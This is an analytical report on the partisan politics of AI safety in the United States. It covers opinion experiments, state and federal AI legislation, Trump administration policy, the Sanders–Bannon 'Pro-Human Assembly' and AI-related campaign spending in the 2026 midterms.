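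The focus groups can't establish that conservatives trust events more than technology executives, because Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two scripts and gives no sample sizes. It also made other changes between the rounds. In the August script, Engagious admitted that the risk sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising. The July script also named the three executives together, so conservatives may have disliked one of them, all of them, or the idea of taking a company's word about its own product.

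Participants in the first round supported six specific policies, including government testing and a way to switch systems off, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Conservatives preferred the specific measures to "more regulation" in general. Polling people only on the general idea could therefore make the parties look further apart than they are on actual bills.

### What an endorsement cost *Nature*

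Advocates also have to consider how their own political choices affect their credibility. The best evidence comes from science, where the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, surveyed 4,260 Americans in the summer of 2021. Half of them, chosen at random, read about the endorsement, and the other half read about the journal's new visual design. Zhang compared the answers of the 3,885 people who preferred either Trump or Biden.

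The effects below are in standard deviations. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. An asterisk marks an effect that could easily be due to chance.

| Effect of reading about the endorsement | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* gives informed advice | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| *Nature* is unbiased | −0.63 | +0.05* |
| American scientists give informed advice | −0.13 | +0.05* |
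| American scientists are unbiased | −0.16 | +0.02* |

The gap between Biden and Trump supporters on whether *Nature* gives informed advice grew from 0.39 to 1.35 standard deviations. The journal lost trust among Trump supporters and gained almost none among Biden supporters. When Zhang offered participants articles about how well vaccines worked against new variants of COVID-19, 37% of Trump supporters who had not heard of the endorsement asked for the one from *Nature*, compared with about 23% of those who had. The endorsement had no clear effect on anyone's view of Biden or Trump.

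Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin (2024), in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"*, reran the analysis on Zhang's data and got the same results, apart from trivial exceptions. Their further tests confirmed the loss of trust in *Nature*, but gave weaker support to the claim that trust in scientists in general also fell.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to existential-risk advocates. Zhang warns that *Nature* may be unusual, since people may see so famous a journal as representing science as a whole. Few Americans know any AI safety group that well. An endorsement by such a group might do more harm than *Nature*'s did, because it could be the only thing a voter ever learns about the group, or less, because the group has little trust to lose. In Zhang's data, trust fell two to three times as much among Trump supporters who had thought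 an endorsement very unlikely as among those who were sure that *Nature* had made one. If the same pattern holds for advocacy groups, those with a reputation for neutrality would lose the most trust by endorsing a candidate.

What the organisation does also matters. Zhang contrasts the result with an earlier experiment by Kotcher and colleagues, in which climate scientists who argued for particular policies lost little or no credibility. Supporting a bill on AI testing is more like arguing for a climate policy than endorsing a presidential candidate. Zhang's experiment does not show whether *Nature* would have lost as much trust by criticising Trump without endorsing Biden, and it did not test an organisation that supports candidates from both parties. It also does not apply directly to labels that opponents impose, such as Trump's description of Anthropic as "radical left".

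### Repeated exposure and rival messages

Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiment read five headlines once, and those in Zhang's read a single message. Neither experiment measured whether the effect lasted. A voter may see the same campaign advertisement twenty times, which could strengthen its effect or make it tiresome. Voters also choose what to read, and a conservative who is shown a warning about AI in an experiment might never have clicked on it otherwise. The average effect in an experiment may therefore be larger than a campaign could achieve with the same words.

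Researchers have studied longer exposure less rigorously. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people before and after a Harvard event about a book that Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. For about an hour, Soares argued that advanced AI threatens extinction, Kestin raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the risk if companies went largely unimpeded rose from about 50% to about 70%. Of the 15 who knew only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

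An hour of argument that includes objections is closer to how people make up their minds than a set of headlines is. But Kestin and Soares had no comparison group, and their audience had chosen to attend and was already worried. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if unconvinced people were more likely to leave early, the measured rise would be larger than the real one. The survey did not ask about politics.

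Rival messages are harder still to study. Hoes and Gilardi showed warnings to some people and good news about AI to others, but no group saw both, so their results do not show which message would have more influence on people who heard both. Engagious tested a script in favour of fast AI development, and participants did not believe its promises about health, food and the economy. An industry campaign with millions of dollars to spend would drop those promises and look for more convincing arguments. It might first try arguments about China, since some of the conservative men worried that American rules would not restrain China, although most of those men also supported a binding international agreement.

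## How American lawmakers and the White House divide

Democrats and Republicans in state legislatures already disagreed about AI in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT, but they disagreed more about how to regulate it than about whether it was risky. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed legislators and then traced the history of AI laws in three states to find out what makes the parties divide over an AI bill (*How New Issues Become Polarized*, 2026).

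Jacobson and colleagues emailed their survey to all 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices replied, a response rate of about 2%. Nobody from California or Texas took part. Republicans made up 65% of the respondents, compared with 54% of all state legislators. People who answer an email about AI policy also probably care more about the subject than their colleagues do.

| Legislators' position, 2021–22 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
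|---|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% | 6 |
| Governments need to regulate AI formally | 67% | 38% | 29 |
| Risks outweigh benefits: autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% | 36 |
| Risks outweigh benefits: AI in policing | 51% | 18% | 33 |
| Risks outweigh benefits: automating labour | 30% | 18% | 12 |
| Risks outweigh benefits: self-driving cars | 28% | 31% | −3 |

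A further 53% of Republicans wanted governments to monitor AI and offer incentives without formally regulating it, and 8% would have let companies regulate themselves. The sample included only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so the 29-point gap on formal regulation has a margin of error of about 17 points either way. The parties very probably differed on this, but the true gap could have been anywhere from 12 to 46 points. The six-point gap on risk could easily be due to chance.

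### Four triggers of partisanship

Jacobson and colleagues identify four features of a bill that can divide the parties: how its supporters define the problem, which policy tool it uses, who testifies, and which existing policy field it falls under.

In Idaho, supporters saved a bill by shifting their argument from bias to transparency. Courts can use software to estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial, and a 2019 bill by Representative Chaney, a Republican, would have required proof that such software was free of bias. Opponents replied that racial bias in the software was speculative or nonexistent, while the unfairness of the bail system it might replace was real. Chaney's side then argued that nobody could see how much weight the software gave each factor. The legislature dropped the requirement to prove the software unbiased, kept public access to its documents, and passed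 the bill unanimously.

The American Bail Coalition, a trade group for bail insurers, was also central to drafting the bill, because its members lose business when courts release defendants without bail. Republicans in the survey gave much more weight to private companies' advice than Democrats did. This usually makes them wary of regulation, but it can lead them to support regulation when a new technology threatens an established industry.

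In Illinois, legislators' support for AI rules depended on the policy tool. In 2019, members of both parties voted to require employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to review video interviews. Two years later, an amendment required employers who relied solely on AI to choose whom to interview in person to report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state. The amendment carried no penalties, and Representative Wheeler, a Republican, defended it as "dipping our toe in the water". A small group of Republicans still voted against it, and some legislators called the reporting a burden on small businesses.

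Two Colorado bills drew very different witnesses. In 2021, legislators debated a bill requiring insurers to test their pricing systems for discrimination and report the results. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed it or asked for radical changes. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, no academics testified, and the vote followed party lines. A year later, six academics supported a bill to pause purchases of facial recognition systems by police and schools. Only two witnesses opposed it, one from a trade association and one from Clearview AI, a young company with little lobbying experience. Republicans split on this bill, even though a pause is stricter than a reporting requirement.

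Legislators were deeply divided over police use of AI, but the facial recognition bill also covered schools, which kept the debate from becoming another argument about crime. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping", in which supporters look for the policy field where a proposal will meet the least partisan resistance.

These cases cannot show which trigger matters most, because several things changed at once in each comparison. The Illinois amendment introduced the issue of racial bias as well as a stricter tool. Colorado's insurance bill regulated private companies, while its facial recognition bill restrained the government, which many Republicans find easier to support. All the bills became law, so the study also cannot show which triggers are strong enough to defeat a bill.

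Party positions on regulation can also move quickly. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 75% to 84% among Democrats and from 43% to 68% among Republicans, which narrowed the gap from 32 points to 16. As in the state survey, the parties differed more on policies than on what they expected AI to do. Most of these officials did not expect to make decisions about AI soon, and they answered before Donald Trump returned to office and gave Republicans a clear signal against regulation.

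### State votes on catastrophic risk

California's SB 53 concerns catastrophic risk, unlike any of the four case studies. *SB 53* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, traces the bill to SB 1047, a 2024 bill intended to prevent "potential catastrophic harms" from the most powerful models. Legislators voted on SB 53 before and after it imposed safety duties on developers.

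| Vote on SB 53 in 2025 | Main contents at the time | Result | Republicans in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate, 28 May | Whistleblower protection; a plan for public computing | 37–0 | 10 of 10 |
| Assembly, 12 September | The same, plus published safety plans, incident reports and fines | 59–7 | 4 of 20 |
| Senate, final vote, 13 September | As in the Assembly | 29–8 | Probably 2 or fewer |

The totals come from LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), which gives no party breakdown. A floor analysis by the California Legislature (2025) lists the senators who voted for the bill in May, and Plural Policy, a legislative database, shows ten Republicans in the Senate. The four Republicans in the Assembly vote appear among the 59 names in FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). The estimate for the final vote assumes that all eight opponents were Republicans.

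In the spring the bill had no recorded opposition, according to an early committee analysis in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). Its author, the Democratic senator Scott Wiener, justified it partly by accusing the new federal administration of "shredding the guardrails" on AI, but every Republican senator still voted for it. Over the summer, amendments added requirements to publish safety procedures and, from 2030, to hire an independent auditor. By July the state Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade groups opposed the bill unless legislators changed it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

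Legislators then removed the audit. They also cut the fine from $10 million to $1 million per event, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line*. Most Republicans still did not vote for the bill. At least nine in the Assembly did not vote at all, which has the same effect as voting no in California because a bill needs a majority of all members. Republicans were therefore less hostile than in Colorado's party-line vote on insurance, but support was far short of May's unanimity.

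SB 53 supports the idea that Republicans will accept catastrophic risk as a problem but resist binding duties to address it. The bill was about severe risks from advanced AI throughout, but its Republican support fell as its measures became stricter. However, the business lobby joined the debate at the same time, and in July the White House published an AI plan that put speed first. Either could have reduced that support even if the measures had stayed the same.

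KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reports that Anthropic praised California's new AI transparency law and Meta called it "a positive step". But 165 companies and organisations had opposed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, the year before, and that bill divided the Democrats. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024), Nancy Pelosi called it "more harmful than helpful", and Ro Khanna, Zoe Lofgren and six other Democrats in Congress wrote to Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor, with their objections. Devon Mathis, a Republican in the Assembly, supported the bill. Newsom vetoed it. Pelosi, Khanna and Lofgren all represented the San Francisco Bay Area, where many AI companies are based, so local economic interests are a more likely explanation for their opposition than party.

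New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Its sponsors, both Democrats, presented it as protection against catastrophe. The New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* cites warnings about biological attacks and "society losing control" of AI. The act requires the largest AI developers to adopt safety protocols for severe risks, and it became law on 19 December, according to the Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025).

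In the same session, the state Senate passed a broader bill against discrimination by AI systems, but it died in the Assembly, as City & State's *Albany Agenda* (2025) reports. This resembles Idaho, where transparency measures succeeded and measures against bias did not. But Democrats controlled both chambers in New York, so they could pass or abandon either bill without Republican help. The outcomes are therefore better evidence of Democratic priorities, or of lobbyists' influence, than of agreement between the parties.

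### The Senate's 99–1 vote and the bills in Congress

The most lopsided vote on AI in Congress was over whether states could regulate it. Trump's 2025 budget bill originally included a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, which the House approved. States that regulated AI anyway would have lost access to $500 million in federal funds. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues note in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* that 17 Republican governors had opposed it, along with attorneys general and state legislators from both parties.

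This vote exaggerates how far the parties agreed, because senators who had liked the provision gained nothing by defending it once it was clearly going to fail. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) reports that the Republicans who led the resistance argued that the moratorium would allow deepfakes (realistic AI imitations of people), endanger jobs and infringe on states' rights. Conservatives already had reasons to want rules in those areas, and the vote was not about extinction. Existential-risk advocates who wanted to keep state safety laws benefited from these Republicans' votes without having persuaded them of anything about catastrophe.

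Two proposals in Congress deal more directly with advanced AI. In September 2025, the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to submit their most advanced systems to federal testing before release. A year later, Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI legislation. Hawley's support for compulsory testing, a strict policy tool, makes him a clear exception to the pattern among state Republicans.

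In March 2026, Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who sits with the Democrats, and the Democratic representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a much more drastic bill. It would halt construction of AI data centres until the government required reviews of AI products. Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports that it would also give the public half of the largest AI companies through a state investment fund. Sanders presented the bill as a way to take control of AI from "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs".

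Hawley might agree with that description of the companies, but public ownership would raise one of the oldest disagreements between the parties. The Sanders bill therefore combines a halt on data centres, which could attract some Republicans, with public ownership, which almost none would accept. To support the Hawley–Blumenthal approach, Republicans would have to accept more federal power over companies, but not a transfer of wealth.

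### The Trump administration's policy

Trump's second administration began by rejecting safety as the main subject of AI policy. Soon after Trump revoked Biden's executive order, Vice President JD Vance told a Paris summit in February 2025 that he had come to discuss "AI opportunity" instead of AI safety. The government's AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Jacobson and colleagues treat both events as signs that AI policy was becoming more partisan.

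The administration's main argument was competition with China. The plan the White House published in July 2025 had 103 recommendations and called AI "a race to achieve global dominance", according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). Under this argument, a safety rule that delays an American company by six months gives China six months to catch up. One reply is that an international agreement could slow both countries together. But at a summit in India in February 2026, the administration promoted "the rejection of global governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Rejecting international rules makes the race harder to escape, which makes the case against domestic rules look stronger.

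The administration kept pursuing pre-emption of state AI laws after the Senate rejected it. In December 2025 Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge those laws in court. A legislative framework the White House proposed in 2026 would override them without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Pre-emption can be compatible with safety if a strict federal law replaces the state ones. This framework would replace them with lighter federal standards, so advocates of any party had a practical reason to oppose it.

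The dispute with Anthropic was over the limits the company set on the government's own use of its models. Trump told federal agencies to stop using them. By May, three months later, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) had agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

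The administration opposed telling companies how to build AI, but it was willing to punish one for its terms of sale. This fits poorly with a simple division between a party that favours regulation and one that favours free enterprise. In the terms of Jacobson and colleagues, the argument had become part of the field of national defence, where many Republicans expect companies to defer to the government.

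In June 2026 the administration accepted a limited form of safety review, for cybersecurity. In an executive order of 2 June, it asked developers to submit their models voluntarily so that the government could check them for security risks. The White House presented the order as a way to protect critical infrastructure and keep American AI ahead. This is close to what Jacobson and colleagues call subsystem shopping, since AI safety groups had made pre-release review a central demand under Biden. The order left out how the reviews would work, and on 9 September a coalition used ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to ask Trump to publish the confidential framework behind them.

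Later that month Trump was still dismissing the dangers of AI as a "hoax", according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). On 29 September, however, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, says the accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight.

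The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026), and Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes it as self-policing. Vance said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. At the same event, Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

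The accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House announced some on 3 December after its AI task force met the six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. Each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. It is to have minimum standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027, and should aim to have an independent committee of its board meet by then to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

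California's Democratic legislature had removed an audit requirement from SB 53 fifteen months earlier, so Trump's accord goes further than the state law on this point. But companies face a civil penalty for ignoring SB 53 and only embarrassment or the president's displeasure for ignoring the accord. Anthropic's experience in February suggests that the president's displeasure can be expensive, but it depends on one person's priorities, and a company could incur it by being too cautious.

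The administration's position had shifted since Vance's speech in Paris. By December it was arranging for companies to monitor the safety of their models, and Anthropic was one of its partners. Its choice of policy tools changed less. The accord falls somewhere between informal government oversight and industry self-regulation, and 61% of Republican state legislators in the 2021 survey preferred one of those two approaches.

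### Republicans against the administration

Some of the strongest resistance to Trump's AI policy came from Republicans. In 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee briefly accepted a five-year moratorium on state AI laws, then withdrew her support and sponsored the amendment that removed the moratorium. Tennessee already had a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices, which gave her a local reason to defend state powers. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida also opposed federal pre-emption, and in December 2025 he proposed state rules on AI and data centres.

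Hawley's disagreement with the president goes further, covering federal regulation as well as states' rights. Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026), relaying a Politico report, describes Hawley's "populist push" as exposing a split with Trump over the president's hands-off approach and the billionaires behind the technology. Hawley is otherwise a firm Trump ally, so the split doesn't reflect a moderate Republican drifting towards the Democrats.

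More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the broadcaster MS NOW in September 2026 that they took AI's risks seriously, despite the president's "hoax" remark. That was a small share of the about 270 Republicans in Congress, but the reporters spoke to only some of them. A member could also say they took the risks seriously, welcome the accord and still vote against Hawley's bill.

Lawmakers and the White House divide differently on each question. The dispute over whether states may regulate AI has been mostly among Republicans, with the White House and its allies in Congress against many governors and senators. Republicans also disagree with one another about whether advanced AI is dangerous. Evidence from California suggests that the parties divide over legally binding duties for developers, though Hawley's bill crosses party lines and some Democrats close to the industry opposed the duties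 in SB 1047.

The split among Republicans mattered more for federal policy in 2026 because their party controlled both Congress and the White House and could stop any bill. Its leaders kept the question from reaching a floor vote, which also kept the party's disagreement out of the voting record. Democrats won the House in November, so they will be able to bring AI bills to a vote there from January 2027. Republicans would then have to choose between Hawley's position and the president's, and a bill sponsored only by Democrats would give them an easy reason to side with the president.

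## Cross-party alliances and campaign money in the 2026 American elections

Seven weeks before the midterm elections, Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump White House adviser, spoke one after the other in Washington in favour of stricter control of AI. The Future of Life Institute organised the event, the "Pro-Human Assembly", to unite different political camps behind a common platform. Donors worried about AI safety were also funding Democratic and Republican candidates through separate committees. Both efforts depended on the cause not becoming tied to one party, and the November elections strained the donors' effort much more than the alliance.

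### The Pro-Human Assembly

*The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026), a hostile account from the World Socialist Web Site, gives the fullest list of speakers. Speakers from the left and the unions included Liz Shuler, head of the AFL-CIO, America's largest union federation; Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers; Senator Richard Blumenthal; and Representative Greg Casar. Those from the right included Senator Marsha Blackburn, Representative Chip Roy and Amy Kremer, whose group Humans First was running a 35-stop bus tour against data centres. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, adds Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher.

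Curi (2026) reports in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* that Sanders called regulating AI "as American as apple pie" and said Congress had been asleep under both parties. He wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Chinese president Xi Jinping to pause the development of advanced AI. He also told AI executives to stop funding super PACs that attack candidates who favour strong rules, and promised a bill with Casar to ban developing superintelligence. Stan (2026) reports in *Hit the brakes* that Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren also backed a pause on advanced AI the next day.

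Bannon also demanded tougher restrictions at home, but he began with China. He wanted the United States to "quarantine every aspect of the ecosystem of artificial intelligence" from the Chinese Communist Party, with no chip sales and no access to American technology. He sounded much like Sanders on the companies, saying that Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs".

*Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (Javaid and Huo, 2026) describes the two men's policy proposals as far apart. The proposals could in principle be combined, since limits on chips might help enforce a treaty. But a government that had already cut China off completely would have little left to offer in negotiations, and Beijing would have little reason to trust it.

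The disagreement also suggests that the two men may fear different things. Someone who fears extinction needs every capable developer to stop, because an American company could lose control of a system without any Chinese involvement. Someone who mainly fears Chinese power needs China to stop, and might regard an American pause as dangerous. Sanders's treaty better fits a fear of extinction and Bannon's quarantine better fits a fear of Chinese power, although Bannon also demands restrictions at home, which shows that he is worried about more than China.

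The reported speeches do not show that the two agree about extinction, but they do agree about more than the companies' wealth. In October 2025 Bannon signed a Future of Life Institute statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The statement mentioned extinction alongside unemployment and lost liberties, so a signature does not show which of these concerns led someone to sign.

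The institute wrote its platform in the same way. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) describes 33 principles the institute issued in March, including that humans must remain in charge of AI and keep their agency and liberty. A trade unionist can read this as a promise about jobs, a religious conservative as a defence of human dignity, and an existential-risk advocate as a demand never to build a system people can't switch off. The wording is broad enough for a bill on liability or testing, where supporters need only agree on the text. It would be less useful for a treaty, because the sacrifices a treaty requires make sense only to people who think the danger is very large.

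In January, the Assembly also launched a coalition of more than 50 organisations to lobby state legislatures. State laws suit such an alliance because its members can defend them against federal pre-emption without agreeing on what to do about China.

The alliance drew criticism from the socialist left as well as from the industry. Writing for the World Socialist Web Site, Joseph Kishore called Bannon a fascist, accused Sanders and the unions of giving the far right political legitimacy, and argued that the alliance would disorient people who oppose Trump. He also noted that the institute took money from Elon Musk, and about $665 million in cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum network, while its speakers denounced oligarchs. The donations don't show that either man chose the platform, and a ban would now hurt Musk's own AI company. The complaint about legitimacy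 is harder to answer because it concerns a harm outside AI policy that even a successful AI law would not remove.

Hostility to AI on the nationalist right predates the Assembly by at least a year. In September 2025, Josh Hawley attacked the technology at the National Conservatism conference in Washington, an annual meeting of politicians and intellectuals from that wing of the Republican coalition. He called it a transhumanist project that worked against "the working man". Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist who has long warned about extinction from AI, told the same audience that the AI industry shared almost none of their values. Both speakers treated AI as a threat to tradition, faith and national loyalty. Conservatives at the Assembly therefore had their own reasons for coming, beyond any they took from the AI safety camp.

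### Who paid for the campaigns

The largest pro-industry network is Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025 and wants light regulation and one national standard. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. The network supports Democrats through its arm Think Big and Republicans through its arm American Mission. *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (Axios, 2026) reports that Leading the Future sent each arm $10 million in the second quarter.

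Public First, founded to oppose it, also has a group for each party. Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, and Defending Our Values supports Republicans. Each is led by a former member of Congress from the party it supports, according to Citation Needed, a newsletter that tracks technology money in elections. Both groups belong to a network around a nonprofit, Public First Action, which has received $40 million from Anthropic, by Gage's count. Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go towards elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). The restriction separates the company from particular candidates, but money that pays for a nonprofit's staff and lobbying can free other donations for campaigning.

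Gage classes two newer groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, as AI populists and describes their goal as making the industry's money toxic and making Democrats the party that stands up to the industry. That would give Democrats ownership of the issue, which Public First set up a Republican arm to avoid. Guardrails Alliance takes money from AI company employees and from unions of teachers and professors. Tomorrow Together has leaders from Democratic politics, including Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign.

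### What the spending totals count

News reports' totals for AI money in the midterms range from $72 million to $250 million, mostly because they count different things. The lowest total, which Gage takes from a tracker run by the publication Transformer, covers independent expenditures, the money that super PACs spend for or against candidates. The tracker draws on Federal Election Commission filings every six hours, according to Transformer's *About This Tracker*. The highest total, from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), also includes money from the cryptocurrency industry.

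Other totals measure donations. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) totals donations from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and to nonprofits that don't have to disclose their donors. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports how much Leading the Future said it and its affiliates had raised.

| Total | Source | What it counts |
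|---|---|---|
| $72.3 million | Gage | Independent expenditures by AI-focused super PACs up to 6 November |
| $79 million | Sataua | Spending by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats |
| $250 million | White | Spending by crypto and AI super PACs together |
| Over $180 million | Campaign Legal Center | Donations to super PACs and nonprofits by late September |
| Over $140 million | Axios | Money the Leading the Future network said it had raised by April |
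| $75.8 million | Citation Needed | Money raised by Leading the Future's three super PACs by July |

The figures are compatible because they cover different categories. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts crypto's share at $170 million, which leaves about $80 million for AI, almost exactly Sataua's figure. The $79 million and $72.3 million figures probably differ because the two trackers include different committees. The last two rows probably differ because of Leading the Future's nonprofit affiliate, Build American AI, and perhaps unpaid pledges.

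By Transformer's figures, the safety and populist groups together spent $44.4 million, while the industry's super PACs spent $27.9 million.

### A Democratic primary in Manhattan

The most expensive fight over AI safety was within one party, in the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. One of the candidates, Alex Bores, had co-written the state's RAISE Act. According to Sataua, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending at $21.3 million. Fortune (2026) puts the two AI camps' spending at $27 million, which seems to include other pro-safety groups.

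Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who promised on election night to take no cues from either of the big AI companies. But Stan (2026) points out in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. The result was therefore a defeat for Public First's candidate, and possibly for AI money in general, but not for regulation.

The race also distorts any measure of how bipartisan Public First was. By July the network had spent $15.6 million supporting Democrats and $4.7 million supporting Republicans, according to Citation Needed. Subtracting Leading the Future's share from Sledge's total leaves about $13.2 million that Public First spent on Bores. It had spent about $2.4 million on all other Democrats, or less if Sataua's higher figure for Bores is right. Outside Bores's Manhattan district, the main AI safety network had therefore spent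 more supporting Republicans than supporting Democrats.

### The results in November

Gage reports that the Democrats Public First backed won and most of the Republicans it backed lost. The Democratic winners included Manny Rutinel in Colorado, Brian Poindexter in Ohio, Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania and Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53, in California. Among the Republicans, Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer lost in Texas, Rhett Marques in Alabama and Scott Singer in Florida. Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska is the only Republican winner Gage names.

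Sataua and White independently confirm the results for Rutinel, Marques, Singer and Ricketts. White adds that Public First's money for Marques and Ricketts went to their primaries. A donor who helps a candidate win a primary has achieved their aim, even if the candidate later loses for other reasons, so it is a little harsh to count Marques as a failed bet on a Republican.

Gage counts 11 defeats for the populist groups' 11 targets, six for Tomorrow Together and five for Guardrails Alliance. Both lists include Jon Husted, who lost the Senate race in Ohio, so the 11 targets were ten people. Post-election reports by White and Sataua confirm that Husted, Roger Marshall in Kansas, Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana lost or conceded. On 4 November White still listed two of the other races, in Arizona and California, as too close to call, so the tally for those two relies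 on Gage's later update.

Gage also writes that Leading the Future lost every competitive general-election race it entered. It did lose the three in which it backed Republicans, but it also backed Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat who won by about five points in a district that Sataua lists among the most competitive. Gage mentions that victory separately.

The table shows seven races in which at least one of these networks spent money, in the primary or the general election.

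| Race | Industry network | Safety or populist groups | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | For Graham (R) | – | Andrews (D) |
| Montana, 1st district | For Flint (R) | Guardrails Alliance against Flint | Forstag (D) |
| North Carolina, 1st district | For Buckhout (R) | Guardrails Alliance against Buckhout | Davis (D) |
| Florida, 25th district | For Moskowitz (D) | Public First for Singer (R) | Moskowitz (D) |
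| Alabama, 2nd district | – | Public First for Marques (R) | Figures (D) |
| Colorado, 8th district | – | Public First against Evans (R) | Rutinel (D) |
| Nebraska, Senate | – | Public First for Ricketts (R) | Ricketts (R), against an independent |

The Democrat won all six races between a Democrat and a Republican, so the candidates' parties alone would have been enough to predict every result. Predictions based only on which side the safety and populist groups supported would have been wrong in Florida and Alabama. In Florida, industry money backed the Democrat and safety money backed the Republican, the reverse of the usual alignment.

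### Why the results are hard to interpret

Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that the midterms swung heavily to the Democrats, who won control of Congress. In such a year, a Republican backed by Public First had a poor chance of winning whatever voters thought of AI. Marques lost even though Alabama had redrawn the district in his party's favour, and Texas had done the same for De La Cruz and Mealer. To isolate the effect of AI money, researchers would have to compare these candidates with Republicans in similar districts who received none. If those Republicans also lost by about five points, Singer's five-point defeat in Florida would not be evidence of how AI safety affected the race.

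Of the ten politicians the populist groups opposed, only Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, belonged to the party that the national swing favoured. The swing cannot explain his defeat, but a loss in a single race could have many other causes.

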